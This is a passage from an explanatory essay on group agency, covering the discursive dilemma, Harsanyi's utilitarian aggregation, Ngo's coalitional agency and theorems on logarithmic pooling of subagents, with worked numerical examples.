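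A gradualist can accept most of this and deny that it creates a sharp break in the scale. No organism has complete closure. People can't make vitamin C, and they depend on other people for years after birth. A virus needs a cell's machinery to multiply. In selection, the between-colony term can be large, small or zero. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their theory graded, and expect some collectives to be strong in one respect and weak in another. Mossio and Bich allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have closure, though they think closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

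The reply is right about the ingredients, but the result can still change abruptly, as water does when it boils. If the two colonies in the cooperator example start at 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, the within-colony loss outweighs the between-colony gain, and the overall share of cooperators falls by 1.6 percentage points. With an average of 50%, cooperation spreads if the colonies are further apart than about 66% and 34%, and declines if they are closer together.

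Self-repair can have the same kind of threshold. A machine that can replace none of its ten essential parts eventually stops, and so does one that can replace nine, once the tenth wears out. One that can replace all ten keeps going as long as it finds materials and energy. Each part the machine can replace reduces what its builder must supply, but the machine outlasts the builder's help only if it can replace them all. The number it must supply itself depends on what we assume its surroundings provide. If spare parts of the tenth kind lay about like stones, it would be enough for the machine to supply the other nine.

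## Checking whether a group's judgements differ from its members'

A group may maintain itself without holding any view that its members don't already hold. If the members can say what they think, we can check this by comparing their opinions with the group's decision on each question. Courts, committees and political parties sometimes reach decisions that most of their members consider wrong, and some philosophers take this as evidence that such groups have minds of their own.

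### Three judges and a contract

Suppose a court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

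The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the example to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, though the mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem in 1837. Philip Pettit named the problem the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

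This inconsistency may be uncommon. Each judge has four possible pairs of opinions on the contract and the breach, so three judges have 4³ = 64 combinations. Only six of these, all rearrangements of the votes in the table, produce the inconsistency. If every combination were equally likely, it would occur in about 9% of cases, but finding the real rate would require voting records or simulations.

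With more premises, the group's judgements can differ further from its members'. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, yet no worker is in favour of giving up the pay rise.

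The dilemma also arises when either of two reasons would be enough. In a case from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a convicted person should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but the judges reject each ground by two votes to one.

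A group can also run into the problem over several months. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. Each of those votes could have had majority support, and a majority could still oppose the cuts.

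### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit consider any group of at least two people who judge two basic propositions, P and Q, and whether both are true. They look for a procedure that meets four conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
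- *Anonymity.* If two members swapped all their opinions, the result would be the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality.* The group accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts everything on its agenda that follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure).

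They prove that no procedure meets all four. The judges' opinions are enough to show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must treat propositions with equal support the same way. Let P be "there was a contract" and Q be "it was broken". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "P and Q are not both true". The group must therefore accept all three or none.

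If the group accepts P, Q and "not (P and Q)", it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has not accepted P.

The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, and the three propositions will still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation causes the same problem. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules and even a rule under which the minority wins.

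Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it demanding. A court might reasonably require more votes to establish a breach than to establish a contract. But Dietrich and List later proved a result that allows for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They dropped anonymity and let the procedure treat propositions differently, while keeping universal domain and collective rationality. They also required that the group's judgement on each proposition depend only on the votes on that proposition, and that the group accept whatever its members unanimously accept. For agendas as rich as the court's, the only procedures that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular member's opinions. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences follows from this result, at least for rankings without ties.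 Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the 2002 theorem as the first of a long list.

### What each way out costs

Groups still reach decisions, so in practice they give up one of the conditions, usually systematicity. The verdict of the same three judges then depends on the procedure they use.

| Procedure | Contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
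| Vote only on the conclusion | Left open | Left open | No |
| In sequence: liability, contract, breach | Yes | No | No |
| In sequence: liability, breach, contract | No | Yes | No |

Deciding by premises gives the court reasons for its verdict, but most of the judges reject that verdict. In the workers' case, everyone would reject it. The members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Voting only on the conclusion respects the majority's verdict but leaves the court without an agreed reason for it. That matters if a later case depends on whether the same document was a valid contract.

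When a group decides in sequence, each decision limits the ones that follow. The drawback is that the order affects the outcome, so whoever sets the agenda has power over it. In the party's case, nobody has to set the agenda deliberately, because the order in which the issues came up has the same effect.

Another kind of rule, inspired by computer scientists' work on merging conflicting databases, picks the consistent set of judgements closest to what the members said. The simplest version picks the set that contradicts the fewest individual votes. This version doesn't settle the court's case, because adopting any one judge's opinions would contradict four of the nine votes, which leaves a three-way tie.

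A group could instead accept a proposition only if a large enough majority of its members accept it. With three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. If more than two thirds of the members accepted each of "there was a contract", "it was broken" and "the defendant is not liable", fewer than a third would reject each one. At least one member would then have to accept all three, which no consistent member does. But with three judges, this threshold requires unanimity, and these judges disagree on every question, so the court would decide none of them.

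The group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide, but that would ignore what everyone else knows. Or it could give up universal domain and hope that discussion aligns the members' opinions. Majority voting gives consistent judgements if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything. Our three judges can't form such a row, because each of them disagrees with the other two about something and so would have to stand at an end. Discussion might change that, but it isn't guaranteed to.

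### From the theorem to a group mind

List and Pettit build an account of group agency on these results. An agent needs judgements that are consistent enough to act on. If a group takes all its members' opinions into account, whatever those opinions are, and still forms a complete and consistent view, it must sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. In *Group agency and supervenience*, they conclude that propositionwise supervenience, which failed for the board that voted on a second plant, cannot hold for rational groups in general.

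The group's judgements still depend on its members' opinions as a whole. List and Pettit call this "set-wise" dependence, and because of it they see nothing mysterious in group agency.

Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that List and Pettit rely on Dennett's intentional stance and set three standards of rationality for group agents. The group's attitudes must be consistent with one another, its beliefs must be true as far as possible, and it must have members who can act on its behalf. The discursive dilemma concerns only the first standard.

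Pettit's preferred remedy for inconsistency is deliberation. Members vote, find that the combined result is inconsistent, and discuss which votes to change. He and List hold that members who do this are acting as parts of a group mind that corrects itself. But the members could also be bargaining, each giving way on the questions they care about least. The record of votes might look the same in both cases.

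### Goals that members share

Much joint action involves no judgement that the members reject. Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, set out in *Shared Agency* (2014), explains such cases without a group mind. Suppose two people are painting a house together. On Bratman's account, in outline, they share an intention if:

1. Each intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends this to happen through both people's intentions and through plans that fit together.
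3. Both know all this, and know that the other knows it.

If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their plans don't fit. They can have different reasons for painting it, though, and one might be doing it only for the money. Their shared intention consists of their attitudes and how these interlock.

In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden object that conditions like these don't separate joint action from cases in which each person just responds well to what the others do. They look instead at how people reason. Suppose two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They get £2 each if both choose high, £1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. A player who thinks the other will choose high with probability $q$ expects $2q$ pounds from high and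 $1-q$ from low, so high is better if $q$ is more than one third. But the other player faces the same problem, and neither has a reason to choose high until they expect the other to.

In *team reasoning*, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Both choosing high is best for the pair, so each player chooses high. The goal belongs to the pair, but each player has also adopted it. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) similarly contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals coordinate their intentions, which draws on experiments.

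These theories can describe the court too, because a group can have more than one kind of goal. All three judges may share, in Bratman's sense, an intention to reach a lawful verdict, which would explain why they all accept the result. But only one of them thinks the defendant is liable, so nobody could work out the verdict from the shared intention alone.

### An agent or only a rule?

The judges could reply that the verdict is still theirs because they chose the procedure. This is a good reply if they did choose it and could change it. If they would drop the premise rule as soon as it produced a verdict they disliked, their opinions about the verdict still control the outcome. But the reply doesn't work for members who inherited their rules, as most judges do. Choosing a procedure is also different from choosing its result, so two people who agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin haven't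 chosen heads.

The coin also illustrates why the dilemma alone doesn't show that a group is an agent, since a coin can produce a result that neither person wanted without being an agent. Similarly, a researcher could email our three questions to three strangers, enter the answers in a spreadsheet and apply the premise rule. The output would depend set-wise on the strangers' opinions, just as the court's verdict depends on its members', but neither the strangers nor the spreadsheet would be a group agent.

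A real court may order the defendant to pay, treat its finding about the contract as settled in later cases, and correct a ruling that conflicts with that finding, even after new judges have replaced the original three. This behaviour is better evidence that the court is an agent than the mismatch between its judgements and its judges' own, and a court whose judges always agreed could behave the same way.

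Moen raises a different objection, that members often have an incentive to misreport their opinions. Suppose the court uses the premise rule, and judge 2 mainly wants the defendant to win. She believes there was a contract, but if she votes that there wasn't, the majority rejects that premise and the defendant isn't liable. The court then officially holds that no contract existed, although two of its three judges think one did. Someone who treated the court as a rational agent forming beliefs from the evidence would not have predicted this, because explaining it requires knowing what judge 2 wanted.

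In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit suggest encouraging members to care about the premises, or creating a culture in which people approve of honest voting. Moen replies that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal conditions. How damaging this is depends on the group, since misreporting their reasons may be harder for judges who have to publish them than for members of a party committee who vote in secret.

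The objection also depends on Moen's claim that groups consist of many agents and individual people don't. Moen accepts that group agency might be justified if this distinction is false. Levin thinks it is false, because bodies are made of cells that are themselves agents. Tumours release signals that make the body supply them with blood vessels, which looks a little like a member influencing a group's decision with a false report. If Levin is right, internal conflict alone can't disqualify a group from being an agent unless it also disqualifies people.

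Other sceptics question the whole approach. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that the theorem's conditions naturally describe how groups judge. Kirk Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) analyses statements about what an institution does as statements about what individuals do under rules that people accept. On this kind of account, "the court found the defendant liable" means that the judges cast votes that count as that verdict under the legal system's rules, and it can be true without the court itself believing anything.

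Ludwig may well be right about what makes such statements true, but a defender of group agents can still reply that the verdict is useful for prediction. Under the premise rule, 16 of the 64 combinations of opinions lead to a finding of liability. Someone who wants to know whether the court will order damages needs only the finding, not which of the 16 combinations produced it. Similarly, Dennett's broker can order the same shares with many different movements. This pattern supports describing the court as having a view. But the spreadsheet's output summarises the same 16 combinations, so the case for calling the court an agent still depends on what it goes on to do.

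### Why the argument doesn't carry over to cells

List and Pettit model judgements as assent or dissent. They leave out degrees of confidence. They also leave out preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem about combining utilities covers. A cell doesn't assent to anything, and many of its states, such as its voltage, vary by degrees.

Part of the mathematics still applies to cells. Suppose a tissue grows only when it detects both a nutrient and a growth signal. One of its three cells detects both, another only the nutrient, and the third only the growth signal. If the tissue follows the majority on each chemical, it grows, because two of the three cells detect the nutrient and two detect the growth signal. If each cell first decides whether to grow and the tissue follows the majority of those decisions, it doesn't grow, because only one cell detects both. The first method is the premise procedure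 and the second is the conclusion procedure. Under the premise procedure, a tissue can do something that most of its cells would not do alone.

List and Pettit's argument depends on a demand for consistency that a tissue doesn't face. A court that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has contradicted itself, and its members have a reason to fix that. A tissue doesn't contradict itself when most of its cells detect each chemical but most don't divide. An observer could translate the cells' states into propositions, such as "there is food here", but any contradiction would be in the translation. If the tissue later changed its behaviour, we would need a disturbance test to find out whether it was correcting an error or only responding to new chemical conditions.

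## Deriving a collective's goal from its members' goals

A yes-or-no vote gives someone who barely cares about the result as much say as someone whose livelihood depends on it. A utility function represents how much each outcome matters to a member. If we know every member's utility function, we can ask what the group's own should be.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain results and known probabilities, and it has three conditions:

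- Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group respects unanimity. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

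$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x),\qquad w_i>0.$$

Suppose plan A gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob 0, plan B does the reverse, and plan C gives each of them 5. A coin flip between A and B also gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the flip and plan C, and the pair must be too. If the pair values A at 6 and B at 4, it values the flip at 5, so it must also value C at 5, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5. The pair therefore cannot value C more highly for being fair.

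Real groups sometimes ignore a unanimous preference, but if the violations are small, the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, its utility differs from some such sum by at most half that amount.

The theorem also applies to groups made of groups, since a weighted sum of utilities is itself a utility function. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) examines the merger of two separate coalitions. If the merged group must respect whatever both coalitions agree on, its utility has to be a weighted average of theirs, once all the utilities are suitably scaled.

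### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights a group should adopt, even in the stronger form stated in *Measure of Morality* (2025). That version adds the condition that every combination of member utilities occurs in some state of society. The condition rules out cases in which many sets of weights fit equally well, as they would if all the partners in a firm wanted only profit.

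Utilities have no natural unit, so a weight of 1 means nothing until someone fixes a scale. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) give each member's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add the utilities across members. They show that different sets of reasonable-looking conditions imply different choices of which options to include when setting the scale.

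An example from David Pearce shows how much the choice of outcomes on the scale matters. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale includes only x and y, each of the four gives x a 1 and y a 0, while the fifth does the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the four dies, losing one toy lowers a child's score only slightly. Option x still totals 4, but y now totals almost 5, even though the children's preferences haven't changed.

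The result also breaks down when members disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%. They agree that Bob will pay Alice £1 if it rains and she will pay him £1 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 60p, so unanimity requires the pair to favour the bet. But if the pair values the sum of their money, weighted equally, the bet is worth nothing to it at any probability of rain, because the total is the same whoever wins. Peitler and Schlag note that Philippe Mongin proved a general impossibility result for groups whose members have different beliefs.

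### Two agents and some cake

In 2025 Richard Ngo argued that Harsanyi's answer is too rigid even when members agree about the facts. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get, and they want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum. With ten cakes, they have three choices:

- *Give Alice more weight.* At 0.6 to 0.4, giving her every cake scores 6, an even split scores 5, and giving Bob every cake scores 4. Alice gets everything.
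- *Give Bob more weight.* Bob gets everything.
- *Weight them equally.* Every division scores 5. The merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the slightest outside incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

They could toss a coin for the cake, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Fairness was an early point of dispute about the theorem, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces the debate to a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond. Scott Garrabrant, the mathematician who developed Cartesian frames, rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory for a similar reason. Under that axiom, if you prefer one prize to another, you must also prefer a lottery that offers the first prize to an otherwise identical lottery that offers the second. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should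 be able to bind themselves to a value such as fairness by agreeing to it in advance, even if this breaks the axiom.

Readers of Ngo's proposal made two good objections. One was that Alice and Bob, as he describes them, have no reason to mind a gamble, because an agent with linear utility is as happy with a 50% chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. Suppose the pair can bake ten cakes for the one who is harder to supply or twelve for the other, and neither knows in advance who will be easier to supply. If they always divide their ingredients equally, each expects 5.5 cakes. If they give all the ingredients to the one who is easier to supply, each expects 6, so both should choose that rule.

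The preference for sharing comes from diminishing returns, which a weighted sum can include through each agent's utility function. If each agent's utility is the square root of its number of cakes, equal weights split ten cakes evenly, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 cakes and Bob 3.1.

The other objection was that any sensible bargain is one that a weighted sum could have picked. We can plot each policy the pair could adopt as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Lotteries between policies are policies too, so the points fill a shape without dents. The efficient policies lie on its outer edge, the Pareto frontier, where neither agent can gain unless the other loses. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights. If the edge curves, only one point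 maximizes the weighted sum. In the cake example, the edge is straight, so equal weights leave a tie and the pair needs a coin or some other way to choose.

Ngo accepted the objection about gambles and diminishing returns, but replied that the arrangement falls apart when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal:

- *Lying.* Only Alice knows her utilities and how hard it is to provide her with cake, and she gains if she can mislead Bob about them.
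- *Reneging.* An agent that discovers it will get no more cake has every reason to leave.
- *Outside pressure.* A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. The pair would then spend Bob's resources on feeding Alice.

These replies change the argument. The cake example was supposed to show that a weighted sum is the wrong goal for a coalition, but lying and reneging show only that a coalition may have trouble adopting that goal and sticking to it. A firm has contracts, auditors and courts to keep its partners honest, so a weighted sum might describe its goal fairly well, but two rival states have much less to keep them to an agreement.

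### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which the members agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of on a single utility function. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning each member does best by following it honestly. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter does best by cutting evenly, because the other person can take the larger piece. Ngo also thinks bargaining over procedures is more practical than bargaining over outcomes, since members can't foresee every decision they will face.

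To design such a procedure, he starts with an active inference agent that contains several *subagents*, which are fairly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals. When their predictions conflict, the usual method is to average them, with more weight on the more confident ones. This rewards exaggeration. Suppose one subagent believes a plan has a 60% chance of working, another says 20%, and they count equally. The average is 40%, but the first subagent can raise it to the 60% it believes in by claiming 100%. Ngo replaces averaging with three mechanisms:

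1. *Prediction markets for beliefs.* Subagents trade shares that pay £1 if an event happens. One that believes the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying below 60p or selling above it, and the market price becomes the belief of the whole. Contradictions also offer a profit. If shares in "rain" and "no rain" cost 90p together, anyone who buys both is sure to make 10p.
2. *Auctions for plans.* A trader can profit by predicting one part of a complicated plan, but someone who wants the plan to succeed has to coordinate every part. Subagents therefore bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 but bids 20 to get its way expects to lose 15.
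3. *Votes for values.* No later event shows which values were correct, so a market has nothing to pay out on. Ngo suggests random ballots, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose two equally powerful subagents each value their own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 6. Each expects 5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 6 if both vote for the compromise. However, a subagent can start from an extreme position to win bigger concessions. The vote also produces a probability distribution over outcomes, so the coalition can judge a plan by how closely its likely results match that distribution.

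Ngo conjectures that a group of expected utility maximisers, bargaining under ideal conditions over how to make decisions, would often settle on something like this combination. The market prices would then be the group's beliefs, and the vote results would be its goals. His main evidence is work by Andrew Critch, which suggests that agents with different beliefs should bet their influence on their disagreements, so that whoever predicts better gains power. In the rain example, Alice would have more say in later decisions if it rained.

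Nobody has proved the conjecture. Critch's result supports the market but doesn't establish the auctions or the votes. It is also unclear whether the mechanisms would still encourage honesty when combined, since a subagent with a large bet on some event could bid for plans that would bring it about. Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* leaves open which axiom should replace independence and what makes an agreement binding when nobody outside the agent can enforce it. He suggests that an agent which breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now, but presents this as a hope, not a result.

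One critic doubts that capable agents need a coalition inside them. A basic chess engine, for example, searches ahead and scores positions without containing any subagents. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small animals, some for stinging, some for digesting and some for reproducing, but they cooperate so closely that people mistake the colony for a jellyfish. The critic thinks treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour better than treating it as many. The critic also expects coalitions to be unstable, because the members might pick a leader at random.

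Ngo replies that a random leader would leave everyone far from the Pareto frontier, and that coalitions matter most to agents that still have to learn new concepts. Such an agent benefits if one part can reject another's clever plan on a hunch. The two positions lead to different predictions about the man o' war. If its members still bargain, changing the balance between them, for example by removing some of the stinging ones, should change what the colony pursues and not only how well it catches prey.

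### Goals as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove theorems about a simpler kind of coalition. They describe each agent $i$ by a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, as active inference does, and treat $\log P_i(o)$ as its utility for outcome $o$. They chose this utility because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the training text, but the mathematics applies to any agent described this way.

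There are two standard ways to combine such agents, using positive weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i\beta_i P_i(o),\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The linear pool averages the probabilities. The logarithmic pool multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, and divides by $Z$ so that the results add up to 1. The logarithm of the second formula is Harsanyi's weighted sum, $\sum_i\beta_i\log P_i(o)$, plus a constant. Harsanyi's group would always take the option with the highest sum, while the pool only makes that option the most probable.

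Lee and colleagues say that a member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool $P$ than under its own distribution. The gain is

$$\Delta_i=\sum_o\big(P(o)-P_i(o)\big)\log P_i(o).$$

This simplifies to $H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$. Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the free energy principle. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A member therefore gains if the pool's entropy is lower than the member's own by more than the divergence between their distributions.

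### When everyone gains

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a restaurant. Both like Thai food best. Alice's second choice is pizza and she can hardly bear sushi, while Bob's second choice is sushi and he can hardly bear pizza. Their preferences have equal weight.

| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 | |
| Bob | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.299 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | +0.087 |
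| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.849 |

For Thai food, the logarithmic pool multiplies the square roots of 0.70 and 0.70, which gives 0.70. For pizza and for sushi, it multiplies the square roots of 0.299 and 0.001, which gives 0.017 each. Dividing these values by their total, 0.735, gives the probabilities in the table.

Suppose they dislike each other's second choices less, with 0.29 and 0.01 in place of 0.299 and 0.001. The pool becomes about (0.867, 0.067, 0.067), and each loses 0.044 nats. Surprisingly, they do better together when they dislike each other's second choices more.

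This happens because the pool has two effects on Alice. It moves probability from pizza to Thai food, which she likes, and from pizza to sushi, which she doesn't. With strong dislikes, she gains 0.215 from the shift to Thai food and loses 0.128 from the shift to sushi. With milder dislikes, she gains 0.147 and loses 0.191. Each unit of probability that moves to sushi hurts her less, but two and a half times as much moves there. A strong dislike works almost as a veto, and if each of them nearly vetoes the other's second choice, most of the probability ends up on the restaurant they both want. Any member with a positive weight can veto an option completely by giving it a probability of exactly zero.

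With only two outcomes, no shared favourite can gain when members veto other options. Suppose Alice gives Thai food a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.9, and pizza is the only alternative. The logarithmic pool gives Thai food 0.786, so Alice gains 0.075 and Bob loses 0.250. Lee and colleagues prove that when two members with different distributions face two outcomes, no weights can benefit one member without harming the other. In larger groups, the most extreme member always loses, as Bob does, because the pool lies between the members' probabilities and so dilutes that member's preference.

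With linear pooling, at least one member must lose whenever the members' distributions differ, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions gives a result more uncertain than the members are on average, so the weighted sum of the members' gains is negative. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to picking a member at random and letting that member decide. Bob alone would choose the restaurant half the time, and he would pick sushi in about 30% of those cases.

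With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can benefit every member of a group of any size, whatever the members' weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Lee and colleagues prove this by constructing groups much like Alice and Bob, whose members share a favourite outcome but each have their own second choice, which everyone else finds very unlikely. The theorem therefore shows that such groups exist, but not that they are common. They also prove that, for every group size, there are groups whose members can't all gain, whatever the weights.

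Ngo's cake example is such a case. Suppose there are two cakes and each agent considers an outcome twice as probable for every extra cake it gets. Alice then assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to her getting two, one and no cakes, and Bob assigns the same probabilities to these outcomes in reverse order. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome a probability of one third, and each agent loses about 0.30 nats. Ngo complained about this same indifference in Harsanyi's answer. Other weights don't help, because every pool lies between Alice's distribution and Bob's and so gives each of them less cake on average than their own distribution does.

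### What the gain measures

The gain measures how much better a member does by joining the pool than by keeping its original distribution. But if utility is the logarithm of probability, a member has reason to change that distribution even on its own, since it would do best if its favourite outcome were certain. Alice can square her three restaurant probabilities and rescale them to get about (0.846, 0.154, 0.000002). This gains her 0.130 nats without Bob, more than the 0.087 she gains from pooling. Part of the gain from joining therefore comes simply from concentrating probability on favoured outcomes.

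The measure also fits poorly with the idea that distributions represent goals. It implies that an animal that expects a range of healthy body temperatures would be better off staying permanently at the most probable one. If an agent instead wants its experience to match its whole distribution, any pooled distribution that differs from its own leaves it worse off.

Members can also gain by misreporting their distributions to the pool. In the case with milder dislikes, Alice loses 0.044 if she reports her true distribution. If she reports 0.299 and 0.001 instead of 0.29 and 0.01 while Bob stays honest, she gains 0.142. Lee and colleagues take the members' distributions as given, so their theorems don't cover markets, auctions or any other way to discourage such lies. The theorems address only whether members would benefit from a pool already built from accurate information.

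### Splitting an agent into subagents

We can also use the theory to split one agent into several. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of other agents, from two upwards, that all differ from one another and whose logarithmic pool is the original agent. We choose all but one of these subagents freely, then calculate the last so that the pool matches the original. For example, if an agent has probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and one of its two equally weighted subagents is indifferent between the outcomes, the other needs probabilities of about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). We can also fix some of the subagents beforehand, such as a desire for food and a desire for sleep, and find others that complete the set.

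Replacing a member with subagents doesn't change the group's distribution, as long as the subagents pool to the member's distribution and share its weight in the right proportions. So someone modelling a federation can treat each state as a single member or as a pool of its cities and get the same result, provided the cities meet these conditions.

When a member benefits from joining a group, its subagents may not all benefit. Suppose we split Alice, as she was in the table, into two equally weighted subagents. The first gives sushi a probability of about 0.00001 and the second about 0.09, and they agree on how much more they like Thai food than pizza. Pooling them gives Alice's original distribution, so the restaurant pool doesn't change and Alice still gains 0.087. But the first subagent loses 0.028, while the second gains 0.343. Lee and colleagues prove that any group whose members all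 gain can be split in this way so that not every member gains.

Identical copies of a member gain exactly as much as the member does, and a subagent that is similar enough to a member who gains will also gain. However, Lee and colleagues prove that if an agent is split into subagents that each differ only slightly from the whole, at least one of them won't gain.

Almost any distribution can be split in endless ways, so finding a set of subagents that fits someone's behaviour is no evidence that those subagents exist. Lee and colleagues accept that the subagents in their theorems need not correspond to anything a person could recognise or locate inside a trained model. To show that subagents are real, a researcher would need another test, such as suppressing one and checking whether the behaviour changes as the pool predicts.

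### Whether the pool's goal is borrowed

A logarithmic pool is a probability distribution, like each of its members, so it can join a larger pool. This meets Kulveit's requirement that agents at every level be the same type of object. Harsanyi's theorem meets it too, with utilities in place of distributions. Coalitional agency would meet it only if a combination of markets, auctions and votes amounts to an agent with beliefs and goals, which is part of what Ngo has yet to prove.

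Whether the pool's goal is its own or borrowed from its members depends on what "own" means. The goal might seem borrowed because anyone who knows the members' distributions and weights can calculate it. If a collective's own goal must be more than a weighting of its members' goals, the pool's goal is borrowed by definition, and so is the goal of Harsanyi's group.

Suppose a goal is a collective's own when it can't be derived issue by issue from the members' views. The pool's goal then counts as its own. Alice and Bob both gave Thai food a probability of 0.70, whether their dislikes were strong or mild, but the pool gave it 0.953 when they were strong and 0.867 when they were mild. We can't work out the pool's attitude to Thai food from theirs without also knowing what they think of pizza and sushi. A linear pool would have given 0.70 both times. The logarithmic pool resembles the court whose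 verdict depended on all its judges' opinions taken together, although the pool involves no contradiction and no vote.

The result about splitting makes the stricter sense hard to apply. If a goal is borrowed whenever it equals some weighting of other agents' goals, practically every goal is borrowed, including a person's, because we can always invent subagents whose goals combine to produce it. The test is informative only if we identify the members first and measure their goals separately. We can do that for a firm's partners, who also make choices outside the firm, but not for subagents we inferred from the behaviour of the whole.

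Someone who is free to pick new weights for each decision can also explain almost anything a group does. A fair test would estimate the weights from some of the group's decisions and use them to predict the rest. The two partners, for example, value every pound equally and could divide their income in any way, but they insist on an even split. If they do so even when an uneven split would bring in slightly more money overall, no fixed set of weights will predict their choice. The partnership's goal would then be more than a weighting of the partners' goals, though it might still come from an agreement between them.

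## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

When no fixed weighting of the partners' goals predicts what a partnership does, the partnership may have its own goal or none. Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing this with two models, one in which the members act separately and one in which a single agent acts for all of them. They then change the conditions in both. If the two models' results keep matching, the group behaves as one agent. The method doesn't require a leader or a shared objective, so one could apply it to an improvising jazz band or a market.

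### Matching two models

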